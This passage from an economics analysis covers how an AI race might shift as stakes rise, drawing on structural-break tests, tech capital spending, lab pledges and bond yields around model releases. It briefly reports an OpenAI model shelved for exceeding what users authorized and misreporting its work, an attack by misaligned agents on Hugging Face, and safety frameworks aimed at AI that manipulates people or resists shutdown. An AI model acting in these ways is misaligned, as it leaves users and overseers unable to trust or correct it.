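In 1960, the economist Gregory Chow described the standard test for a structural break. Like Estrella and Fuhrer's comparison, it checks whether separate equations for the periods before and after a chosen date fit better than a single equation by more than chance would explain. The test can show that a relation changed but not why. For the cloud company, all three later rows count as breaks if the analyst tests the level of spending, but only the last two do if the analyst tests spending as a share of current revenue.

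In their 1983 paper *Exogeneity*, Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard called a variable super-exogenous if it meets two conditions. The analyst can estimate how behavior depends on the variable without modeling the process that generates it, and that dependence stays the same when the process changes.

To test this for the cloud company, the analyst finds a date when revenue growth changed, say from 20 percent a year to 80, and adds a marker for the later period to the spending equation. If current revenue is super-exogenous, the marker explains no spending beyond what revenue already explains. Here, once the company expects the faster growth, the marker would show spending higher by 30 percent of revenue, because the original 60 percent reflected an expectation of 20 percent growth.

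A relation's passing this test is reassuring only if the process behind the variable changed, because almost any rule would pass in years of steady growth. Both tests also have low power, so they often miss real changes in short samples, as simulations by Lindé and by Lubik and Surico showed.

### Capital spending by five technology firms

The best long series on the AI build-out comes from Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. It covers the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet (the owner of Google), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which build most of the data centers that AI runs on:

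| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending ($ billions) | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 |
| Change from the year before | | −3% | +51% | +69% | +98% |

The release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 is the obvious breakpoint to choose in advance. Only one year of data comes from before the release, so the analyst has to extend the first period to include 2023, when spending was still flat. Spending averaged $152.5 billion a year over those two years, which is too low by a factor of 2.5 as a forecast for 2025.

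An analysis of spending through the end of 2023 would have found no change. Companies need a year or two to build a data center, so spending could lag well behind a change of mind. Wachter and Wachter say that something unusual happened in 2024, but they got that date from the spending data, so a break test on the same data can't treat the date as chosen in advance.

After a miss this large, a forecaster would refit. Spending grew by an average of 59 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, which gives $607 billion for 2026, a fifth below the companies' forecasts. But other fixed patterns describe the same three years just as plausibly:

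| Pattern carried forward | Forecast for 2026 ($ billions) | Shortfall against 755 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat level of 2022 and 2023 | 153 | 80% |
| Average growth from 2023 to 2025 | 607 | 20% |
| Growth of 2025 repeated | 642 | 15% |
| Growth rate rises by another 18 points | 711 | 6% |

Whether 2026 looks like a second break depends on which earlier pattern the analyst took to be the rule, and three data points are too few to establish what the rule was.

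A Chow test doesn't confirm a break either, even when spending goes from flat to nearly doubling in a year. The test compares a constant growth rate fitted to all five years with separate rates fitted to 2022–2023 and 2024–2026. The test statistic is about 20, but with so few observations it would have to exceed 199.5 to be significant at the 5 percent level. If nothing had changed, a difference this large would still turn up 16 percent of the time.

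Another reason for caution about the 2026 miss is that about three quarters of it comes from Microsoft and Oracle, whose accounts do not follow the calendar year. Microsoft's 2025 figure covers the twelve months to June 2025, but analysts compiled its 2026 figure, which may cover different months. For Amazon, Alphabet and Meta alone, the same method gives $477 billion for 2026 against a forecast of $515 billion, a miss of only 7 percent.

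Later figures widen the gap again. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that the four firms other than Oracle spent more than $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including over $210 billion in the third quarter. In October the firms expected to spend $720–740 billion in the full year, compared with $690 billion for the same firms in Wachter and Wachter's table. Refitted growth for these four gives $575 billion, about 21 percent below what they expected in October. For Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, the gap grows from 7 to about 15 percent.

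None of this proves that the companies follow a new rule, because conditions changed too. Their AI models became much more capable, and demand rose. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) describes strong demand alongside the enormous spending. Amazon told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028, and a company that believes this would build ahead of demand even if it gave no thought to transformative AI. Fitzgerald counted references to superintelligence in the companies' remarks to investors and found none from Amazon or Google. In Wachter and Wachter's own model, the surge comes from firms following the same profit-maximizing rule after a jump in AI productivity.

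Cash flow rules out one simple version of the unchanged rule, in which the four firms always invest a fixed share of the cash their businesses bring in. Under that rule, the cash left over would have risen along with investment. Instead it fell by 70 percent in a year, from $209 billion to $62 billion, while investment rose steeply. Fitzgerald notes that a fine and an inventory bill also reduced Google's figure, but these are too small to account for the fall. The firms are therefore investing a larger share of their cash. They could be doing so because they expect more customers or because they fear losing a decisive race, as in the last two rows of the cloud company's table.

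An analyst could use quarterly data for each firm, with signed customer contracts as a measure of expected demand. Five firms over 16 quarters give 80 observations, but these hold less information than 80 independent observations would because the firms' figures rise and fall together. The analyst would also have to account for supply delays, which can reduce a firm's spending even when it wants just as much capacity. In October, Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

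### Statements, commitments and costly acts in 2026

Spending on data centers shows little about how cautious a company is, since it can use the same building for safety research, serving customers or racing faster. To judge caution, an analyst has to look at what labs and governments said, what they promised and what they gave up. Statements are the weakest evidence of the three, because an actor can make them without changing anything else.

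On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading labs published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had more than 1,200 signatories on July 29 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and 1,324 on August 2 (Willison, 2026). The letter asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, but it didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately. OpenAI also placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future" in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

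In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an immediate slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that labs give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and that companies and governments in democracies agree to limit the rate of progress, then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access whatever its rivals did. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

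Amodei's explanation seems to apply the same rule to changed conditions. In 2023, he writes, models were too weak to show how a dangerous one would misbehave, so nobody could have used the extra time from a slowdown well. Since then, AI has begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face has shown what a group of misaligned agents can do. A company following a rule such as "slow down when extra time would improve safety" would have gone at full speed in 2023 and shown restraint in 2026. This is one executive's account of his own reasoning, and his company may not have followed any such rule, but it gives modelers a reason not to treat every new position as a new preference.

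Two months later, Amodei gave some evidence that Anthropic had given up time in the race. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called this substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. Anthropic also planned to wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it in research on more capable ones. Of the year's actions, the delay is the strongest evidence of a shift in behavior, although a purely commercial company would also want to protect its most valuable asset from theft.

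In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still rejected a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable". This more detailed plan was poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Rivals may have backed the September plan only because it required nothing of them, or they may favor pacing but dislike these terms.

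In late September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short on safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within what users had authorized and at reporting what it had done, and that OpenAI had planned to put it into ChatGPT and its coding product in October.

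The cancellation was costly, but a company that cared only about its customers might also have canceled a model that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work. Suppose a lab worried about catastrophe would shelve such a model 90 percent of the time, and a lab worried only about sales would do so 60 percent of the time. An observer who initially thought the two motives equally likely should then put only a 60 percent probability on worry about catastrophe. The sacrifice was also brief, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

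Basu describes several other developments from the same time. On September 29 OpenAI presented a range of products meant to make AI more independent in daily life. Altman said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", while it reportedly sought at least $30 billion from private investors. Also on September 29, the leading companies signed the one-page White House accord, which President Trump called "morally binding". Its controls and audits are commitments, so the companies would give something up only if they carried them out.

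The government's conduct is as hard to classify. In June, Trump signed an order for a voluntary review of powerful models before release. A draft had given the government 90 days for each review, but the final order gave it 30, after industry objections described in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Trump had refused to sign an earlier version, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Yet on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, contrasts this forced withdrawal with the order, which disclaims any licensing requirement.

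An analyst who had taken the government's decision rule from the text of the order would have predicted that it would not use compulsion, and would have been wrong within two weeks. This doesn't show that officials had changed their view of the stakes, because they used a power they already had, perhaps under a rule that no earlier model had triggered.

### Safety policies since 2023

The labs' written safety policies go back further, to 2023 and 2024, and labs have since both strengthened and weakened them. Anthropic kept one demanding promise in May 2025 by releasing Claude Opus 4 under the stricter safeguards its policy reserved for more dangerous models, although it had not yet established that the model needed them. In February 2026 it weakened the policy by dropping the pledge to pause. Later that year it went beyond the policy's original terms by admitting embedded evaluators and adding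 the 14-day wait.

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. In April 2025 it revised the framework so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. By November 2026 OpenAI was tightening again, and said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and extended it in September 2025 to AI that manipulates people and to models that might interfere with their operators' ability to shut them down.

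When Anthropic and OpenAI loosened their policies, both pointed to what rivals were doing or might do. OpenAI's 2025 clause is close to a written reaction function, since it lets the company lower its own standard when a rival is careless. Most of the tightening in 2026 came after visible failures. These cases suggest that companies become less cautious under pressure from rivals and more cautious after seeing evidence of danger. A race model should be able to reproduce both effects, though there are too few cases to measure either.

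### Re-optimizing or talking

In 2026, labs may have begun to change their behavior as they saw the stakes rise, or they may have talked about restraint and kept racing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, gives grounds for suspicion by pointing out that Anthropic called for a slower race while it was winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could have protected its lead. That motive explains less about why Altman and Musk supported a slowdown, since their companies were behind by Karpf's account, but they gave up little by supporting it.

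The investment plans show no response to the calls for pacing. In July, the four firms that Fitzgerald follows expected to spend $720–745 billion in 2026. In October, after the September essay and the rivals' support for it, they expected to spend $720–740 billion. The change came from Microsoft's late deliveries and a higher minimum at Meta. The firms also signaled that spending would rise further in 2027. This is only modest evidence for the skeptical reading, because most of the money for 2026 was probably committed by September and the firms that build data centers are not exactly the same as those that would have to slow their research.

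The two readings are also hard to separate because a lab that sincerely wants everyone to slow down may keep racing until the others agree. In Abraham and colleagues' two-country model, described earlier and applied here to labs, a lab that puts the harm from acceleration at 20 holds back only if it trusts its rival to do the same. Without that trust, it will accelerate while sincerely calling for a joint slowdown.

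A lab that estimates the harm at only 8 would also rather have both sides hold back than both accelerate, so it too would call for a joint slowdown and even support a law enforcing one. It would act differently from a lab that estimates the harm at 20 only if its rival held back and nothing compelled it to do the same. In that case, the lab that estimates 20 would still hold back, while the lab that estimates 8 would accelerate.

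Speeches, open letters and support for binding laws are weak evidence of how much danger a lab perceives. The best evidence would be a voluntary limit on development speed that rival labs visibly keep. The White House accord doesn't provide that evidence, because its terms cover controls and audits, not the pace of development.

Embedded evaluators could supply some of the missing evidence. They could record the share of its computing power that a lab put into more capable models before and after July 21, 2026, and check whether any drop was larger than the lab's usual plans would imply. They could also compare Anthropic's six-week delay with earlier ones. The delay is weak evidence of a changed rule if training often slips by six weeks for ordinary reasons. The evidence would be much stronger if such slips are rare and Anthropic holds back again after a rival releases a stronger model.

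The evidence so far supports a limited change. Anthropic gave up some weeks and OpenAI gave up one release, probably in part because both saw more danger than before. Neither company has moved from racing to pacing, and the same acts could come from a rule that always called for more caution after a serious accident. A modeler can prepare a cleaner test by fitting the rule to data up to July 2026 and recording its forecasts of research shares, release dates and delays in 2027 before those data arrive.

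## Inferring expectations from investment and bond prices

A company that builds a data center in 2026 hopes to earn the money back over the next several years, so its decision depends on what it expects AI to be worth by then. The best argument that present data help predict later behavior is based on this. According to the Lucas critique, labs will act differently once they expect more from AI. But companies that look ahead start acting on an expectation as soon as they form it, which may be years before the stakes become decisive. Part of the response to decisive stakes may therefore already appear in present data, and an analyst can try to infer companies' expectations from their actions.

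Economists call this method revealed preference. It has an advantage over surveys and speeches because a company that spends billions on a belief it does not hold will lose money. The analyst still needs a theory that connects the belief to the action, and with a different theory, the analyst can infer a different belief from the same action.

### The productivity boom behind the spending

Wachter and Wachter work out how much more productive AI must have become to justify the data-center spending described in the last section. In their model, the AI sector turns capital K and productivity z into output:

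output = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

In the model, productivity is usually constant, but on rare occasions it jumps, which is called a boom. The stock of data centers doesn't jump with it, so after a boom firms have too little capital for their new productivity and hurry to build more.

How much they build depends on the first-order condition for capital, which says that a firm keeps adding capital until the last dollar earns exactly what it costs. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors require 15 percent a year on AI capital and that the equipment loses 25 percent of its value each year. The last dollar must therefore bring in 40 cents a year:

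(1/3) × (z/K)^(2/3) = 0.15 + 0.25

If z grows by a factor of 2.7, K must grow by the same factor to bring the left side back to 0.40. If investors required a 10 percent return instead of 15, the right side would be 0.35 both before and after the boom, and K would still grow by a factor of 2.7. An analyst can therefore infer the size of the boom from the growth of capital without knowing the required return, as long as the required return did not change. If it fell from 15 to 10 percent over the same period, firms would want 22 percent more capital even without a boom.

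The rest is accounting. In 2022 the five firms spent $155 billion. If this just replaced the 25 percent that wore out, they owned $620 billion of capital. From 2024 to 2027 their spending comes to $2,452 billion. Suppose the boom multiplies the capital they want by B. In the first year they replace what wore out and buy all the extra capital, and in each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger stock:

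620 × (0.25 + (B − 1) + 0.75B) = 2,452

B = 2.69

This calculation matches total spending but not its timing. The model's firms would spend about $1,200 billion in 2024 and $420 billion in each later year, whereas actual and planned spending rises every year. When Wachter and Wachter move the catch-up to the end of the period, the boom is between 3.4 and 5.0. The equipment's lifetime matters less, since the formula gives a boom of 3.0 if the equipment lasts three years and 2.5 if it lasts five. A bigger worry is that forecasts for 2026 and estimates for 2027 make up three quarters of the $2,452 billion, and no firm had issued formal guidance for 2027.

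### From one boom to a range of growth

The AI sector was only about 3 percent of the economy before its 2.7-fold boom, so the boom adds about 5 percent to GDP once capital has caught up. That is far more than the productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over ten years that the economist Daron Acemoglu expects, based on which tasks AI can do. It is also far less than transformative AI would bring. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the "country of geniuses" Dario Amodei has described would require the AI sector to grow another 22-fold after 2027. A company could spend what these firms are spending without expecting anything like that.

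The larger growth figures come from booms that have not happened. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 percent chance of another boom in 2029 and again in 2030, each as large as the first:

| Further booms by 2030 | Probability | AI share of output | Addition to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| One | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| Two | 25% | 39% | 58% |

They chose 50 percent because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about whether a boom will occur. The investment data cannot be used to estimate this probability, because the model's firms do not anticipate the two-year window and invest the same amount through 2027 whatever the probability is. The choice greatly affects the average addition to GDP, which is 26 percent with the outcomes in the table but would be 9 percent if the annual chance were 10 percent and 51 percent if it were 90 percent.

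For the years after 2030, the model uses stock prices. The S&P 500 index pays dividends of about 1 percent of its price. If shareholders require a return of 8 percent after inflation, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year. Wachter and Wachter set the AI sector's long-run growth equal to this figure, which implies a 4 percent chance of a boom each year. This attributes to AI all the dividend growth that investors expect from all companies in the index.

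| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI capital before the boom | $620 billion | 2022 accounts and an assumed rate of wear |
| Investment from 2024 to 2027 | $2,452 billion | Accounts, company forecasts and Wachter and Wachter's estimates |
| Size of the first boom | 2.7 times | Derived, if firms maximize value and the required return is constant |
| Size of later booms | 2.7 times | Assumption |
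| Annual chance of a boom in 2029 and 2030 | 50% | Assumption |
| Annual chance after 2030 | 4% | Stock prices and an assumed required return |

### Other beliefs that fit the same spending

The method relies heavily on the assumption that firms maximize value. Wachter and Wachter say it estimates the boom that managers expect, which may not happen. Managers could be caught up in a bubble, as telecommunications companies were when they laid too much fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s. They could also be underinvesting, out of caution or to protect a monopoly.

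For a race modeler, the most important possibility is that firms are investing because their rivals are. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that firms in a winner-take-all research race together invest more than is best for them as a group. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the AI build-out is this kind of race. As a check, they repeat the calculation for each firm as if it expected to be the sole survivor. The implied boom is 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. (Amazon's figure is probably too low, because its 2022 spending included warehouses.) Every firm's spending therefore implies a large boom if the firm cares only about productivity. The check can't establish whether that condition holds, because the spending figures already include whatever a firm spends out of fear of its rivals.

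The first-order condition can show how much this matters. Suppose that productivity has not risen at all, but a dollar of capital has an extra value to the firm because it lowers the chance of losing to a rival. If that value is 19 cents a year, the firm will keep building until a dollar earns only 21 cents from customers, and it will want 2.7 times as much capital as before. An expected boom can also stand in for a real one. These three beliefs lead to the same desired stock of capital, but not to the same response if a credible truce ended the race:

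| What the firms believe | Capital they want | Capital they want after a truce |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity has already risen 2.7 times | $1,670 billion | $1,670 billion |
| It has not risen, but has a 50% chance of rising 4.9 times next year | $1,670 billion | $1,670 billion |
| It will not rise, but capital is worth 19 cents a year per dollar in the race | $1,670 billion | $620 billion |

This is the same difficulty as separating prize, probability and patience in the earlier data-center example. Mixtures also fit the spending, such as a 1.5-fold boom with a race value of 13 cents. The spending does rule out the possibility that firms both expect little from AI and feel no pressure from rivals, so a race model that assumes this can be dismissed. But it doesn't show how much of the motive is rivalry, which is what a race modeler most needs to know.

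### A model that calls for $25 trillion

Wachter and Wachter take spending as given and solve for a belief that would justify it, so their model necessarily matches the total they fitted. Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, set out in *GATE* (2025), works in the other direction, starting with estimates of the technology and calculating how much the world should invest. Investment in chips and in research that improves hardware and software increases "effective compute", the amount of computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the software. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the tasks people now do, output rises, and some of the extra output is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner chooses investment at every date to give the world the best path of consumption.

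*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the planner would have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 percent of world output. The five technology firms spent $381 billion that year, about one sixty-fifth as much. The planner would invest so much because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year. AI that could do all their tasks would capture much of that value, so getting it sooner would justify a very large investment.

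Potlogea and Ho offer several reasons why nobody is investing on this scale:

- An AI company may capture only a small part of the benefits of its research.
- Investors don't know how much work AI will be able to automate.
- They may expect regulation, or punitive taxes on unusually large profits.
- Physical tasks that need robots may be expensive to automate.
- People may avoid bets with unknown odds, assume that life will go on as normal, or copy one another.
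- The model may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

Epoch AI built add-ons that can test the first two. One makes the planner act as if research spending had only a tenth of its true effect, which barely changes investment in 2025. The other makes the planner uncertain about the technology, with a 50 percent chance that AI can never automate more than 30 percent of tasks. With both, investment falls from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, which is still roughly $16 trillion, or 40 times what the five firms spent. Potlogea and Ho say they cannot identify the main cause of the gap, and they take the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little.

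The gap could mean that investors don't believe in full automation, that they believe in it but something holds them back, or that the model is wrong. The difference matters to a race modeler because each explanation leads to a different forecast. Disbelieving investors might increase spending many times over once a new system convinced them, which is the kind of change at issue in the Lucas critique. Investors who already believe but can't buy enough chips, or can't capture the benefits, would react much less to the same news. If the model is wrong, we can't infer what investors think from the gap. There is some reason to doubt the model, since its default settings also predict world growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

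More years of investment data might not resolve this either. In GATE's add-on for uncertainty, the planner considers several possible technologies that perform identically up to a certain level of computing power, after which all but one stall. The planner can't tell them apart before that level. GATE also has no competing firms, which Epoch AI lists as a limitation. If fear of rivals drives some of today's spending, expected automation accounts for even less of it, and the gap is wider than it looks.

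### Why AI might raise interest rates

AI equipment wears out within a few years, so spending on it is weak evidence of what investors expect in the late 2030s. Government bonds run for up to 30 years, and their prices depend on how much people want to save for the distant future.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the prospect of transformative AI should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, whether people expect it to go well or badly. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. With fewer savers, borrowers have to offer higher rates. In the simplest version of the theory:

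real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth + annual chance of extinction

γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Suppose γ is 1, impatience is 1 percent and people expect 2 percent growth, so the interest rate is 3 percent. If they come to expect 10 percent growth, the rate rises to 11 percent. If they still expect 2 percent growth but also see a 5 percent annual chance of extinction, it rises to 8 percent. A high rate would therefore suggest that people expected something extreme, but not whether they expected rapid growth or feared extinction.

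In an earlier essay, *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Chow and colleagues concluded from low real rates on 30- to 50-year loans that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Rates have not risen sharply since then. Wachter and Wachter use a 2026 yield of 2.7 percent for 30-year inflation-protected American bonds.

The simple formula leaves out uncertainty about growth, which makes people save more and lowers interest rates. In Wachter and Wachter's model, expected long-run growth reaches about 7 percent, yet the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point because the growth is so uncertain. Low rates are therefore weaker evidence of long timelines than the formula suggests.

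Competition could have a large effect in the opposite direction. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect to control AI workers in proportion to their wealth when transformative AI arrives. Each household saves more to get ahead of the others, but none gains ground because they all do it. Bonds have to pay a high return to compete with this motive for holding capital. One-year rates in the model reach 10 to 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent when wealth does not affect who controls AI. Actual rates are far lower, so most savers are probably not in such a race, although a few labs still could be.

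### Bond yields around 30 model releases

Interest rates depend on many things besides AI, so *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at how rates changed when news about AI arrived. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. For each date, it tracks the yields on US government bonds. A yield is the annual return to someone who buys a bond at its current price and holds it until it matures.

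Bond yields fell around the model releases, by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks afterward. The decline typically began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. For 17 releases, the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the release date, and for the other 13 it moved later. Yields fell mainly around the releases in the first group.

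Bond yields move all the time, so a fall around 30 dates could be a coincidence. One of their tests compares the real dates with 5,000 sets of random dates, keeping the number in each year the same. Another keeps the real dates but shifts the record of yields backward and forward in time. The table gives the probability of a result at least this extreme if the releases had no effect, after a correction for testing many bonds at once:

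| Releases | Random dates, 15 days each side | Random dates, 30 days each side | Shifted yields, 15 days each side | Shifted yields, 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 4% | 13% | 8% | 15% |
| 17 that moved the forecast earlier | 0.7% | 4% | 3% | 12% |
| 13 that moved the forecast later | 98% | 74% | 100% | 100% |

The evidence is fairly strong for the shorter window and weaker for the longer one. Yields also fell more around releases where the forecast moved earlier by a larger amount, but that relationship is clear only in the shorter window. The pattern around the 17 releases held when Andrews and Farboodi removed any single date, controlled for other economic news, or looked at each part of the period separately, though removing certain pairs or trios of dates made it statistically insignificant. Neither the S&P 500 nor the shares of the chip designer Nvidia moved consistently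 around the releases. This counts a little against the idea that investors were learning something important about AI, since Nvidia sells to several of the labs.

If the effect is real, it has the opposite sign from the one Chow and colleagues predict. In a standard model with γ equal to 2, it would mean that the average release lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or lowered investors' estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by twice that amount. Over 30 releases, that estimate would fall by 2.9 percentage points, so it would need to have been at least 2.9 percent initially, unless other news kept raising it. Andrews and Farboodi find these numbers surprisingly large and regard the model's assumptions as implausible.

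Bond prices rule out the explanation that only the chance of extinction had changed. An ordinary bond and an inflation-protected bond that mature on the same day are equally useless after an extinction, so a change in that chance alone would have moved both prices in the same proportion. For longer maturities, the prices did not move this way.

### Explanations for the falling yields

Several economists have proposed ways that good news about AI could lower yields. In a newer model by Caleb Maresca, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarizes, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. According to Andrews and Farboodi, this happens because AI shifts wealth toward people who own risky assets. The people whose choices set the price of safe bonds may gain little, or may expect their wages to fall, so they save more.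 Maresca's two models thus predict very high and very low interest rates from the same technology, depending on who expects to benefit and how they can respond.

Ricardo Caballero's explanation is also about distribution, but it does not require anyone to expect a poorer future. Rich households save a larger share of their wealth. If AI makes them richer, total saving rises and interest rates fall.

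Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its bonds safer. By Wachter and Wachter's figures, two extra percentage points of annual growth for 30 years would cut federal debt from about 120 to 65 percent of GDP. If investors had begun to see the government as a safer borrower, the cost of insuring its bonds against default should have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in that cost.

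Companies that expect more from AI borrow to build data centers, which should raise interest rates. Horwich (2026) reports in *How is AI influencing interest rates?* that this borrowing is putting upward pressure on rates, but that weaker investment in housing is offsetting it for now.

None of these accounts explains why yields fell when forecasts moved earlier but did not rise when forecasts moved later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the 13 "slower" releases were not bad news. The probability on a different Metaculus question, whether human-level AI would exist before 2040, rose by an average of 0.5 points around those releases and 1.3 points around the other 17. Most of this movement came in 2022 and 2023, before the forecast approached certainty, so the comparison is weak evidence.

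*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) poses the most serious challenge. It adds open models, whose weights anyone can download. Yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point across 24 closed models, as in Andrews and Farboodi's work, but rose by about the same amount across 23 open ones. Across all 47, the change was close to zero. Björkegren found no meaningful difference by model quality or by the direction the Metaculus forecast moved. However, Andrews and Farboodi report results similar to their main ones when they add Meta and DeepSeek, whose leading models were open during this period.

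If Björkegren is right, yields respond less to AI progress than to who controls AI. Investors may expect closed models to concentrate the gains in a few firms and open models to spread them. That would fit the explanations based on distribution, but Björkegren notes that the response of yields could also reflect a race between open and closed systems. The release dates might also coincide with other market movements by chance, which is hard to rule out with so few events.

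### From investors' beliefs to rivals' choices

A race modeler can use this work to check assumptions about what investors expect, but it doesn't measure the perceived prize for winning. Suppose investors expect two AI companies to earn a total of $1 trillion a year. The companies might split it evenly, or the winner might take $900 billion and the loser $100 billion. An investor who owns shares in both earns the same either way, and if total growth is also the same, bond yields need not differ. But the prize for winning is zero in the first case and $800 billion a year in the second. Share prices of direct competitors would be more informative. If one lab's shares fell whenever a rival released a stronger model, investors would seem to expect the rival to gain at that lab's expense.

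Bond prices and investment also reflect the beliefs of people other than the lab leaders and governments whose behavior the models need to predict. Pension funds and foreign central banks hold government bonds, and cloud companies build most of the data centers. A lab's leaders may expect transformative AI much sooner than either group does, or fear it more. Governments' expectations are even harder to infer, because a state that raced for military advantage would not be maximizing profit, and no market prices what it would do if a rival pulled ahead.

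Investment data can still constrain a race model if the modeler treats the rivalry motive as unknown. In the example above, the motive could be worth anywhere from zero to 19 cents a year per dollar of capital, and the larger it is, the smaller the boom. A modeler could solve the race at both ends of that range, keeping total spending at its observed level. If a truce slows the labs at one end and has no effect at the other, the forecast depends on the size of the rivalry motive, which the modeler cannot infer from spending and bond yields.

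## Using experiments, war games and past cases in which the stakes rose

AI labs have not yet competed for a prize they all considered decisive, so modelers have to look at other settings to see how people behave when the stakes rise. Experimenters have offered villagers about a year's income in a single bargaining game, and television producers have offered contestants even more. Researchers have also staged races for small prizes and war games about advanced AI. In the 1940s, the American government expanded a minor research project into the Manhattan Project, one of the largest efforts of the Second World War. In each case we can ask whether a rule that described behavior at low stakes still worked at high ones.

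### Bargaining and cooperation for large sums

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other player rejects the proposal, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but real responders often reject small shares as unfair. Experimenters who raised the sum from $10 to $100 found no significant change in offers or rejections, so this behavior seemed not to depend on the stakes.

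*Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) tested a much wider range of stakes, from 20 to 20,000 rupees, in villages in northeast India. The experimenters nudged proposers toward low offers, which would otherwise have been too rare to study. Responders were less likely to reject a given percentage of a large sum than of a small one. At the highest stake, about a year's income, only one of 24 responders rejected the offer, according to a summary of the paper, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015). With so few responders, the true rejection rate could be as high as 20 percent. Even so, an analyst with data only up to $100 would have had good evidence for a rule that fails at a year's income.

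In the British television show *Golden Balls*, behavior changed at the low end of the range of stakes instead. Two finalists each secretly choose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot. If both split, they get half each. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) studied 574 finalists from 2007 to 2009. Their jackpots averaged £13,416 and reached £100,150, when the median British worker earned £397 a week.

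For jackpots of up to £500, 73 percent of finalists chose to split. The proportion fell to about 45 percent for larger jackpots, with no detectable effect of size above £1,500. An analyst who had seen only the smaller jackpots might have extended the decline and predicted that hardly anyone would split £50,000, while one who had seen only the larger jackpots would have concluded that the stakes made no difference.

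Finalists also seemed to judge the jackpot by what it could have been. The host announced the highest possible jackpot before a random draw set the actual amount. In early episodes, doubling this maximum raised cooperation by more than 12 percentage points, perhaps because the actual jackpot then looked too small to be worth stealing on television. The effect faded in later episodes, whose contestants had had more chance to learn from watching the show which amounts were normal. Van den Assem and colleagues also describe a study of *Deal or No Deal*, a show about risky choices. Players took similar risks in classroom versions with average prizes of €40 and €400, and on television, where the average was €400,000.

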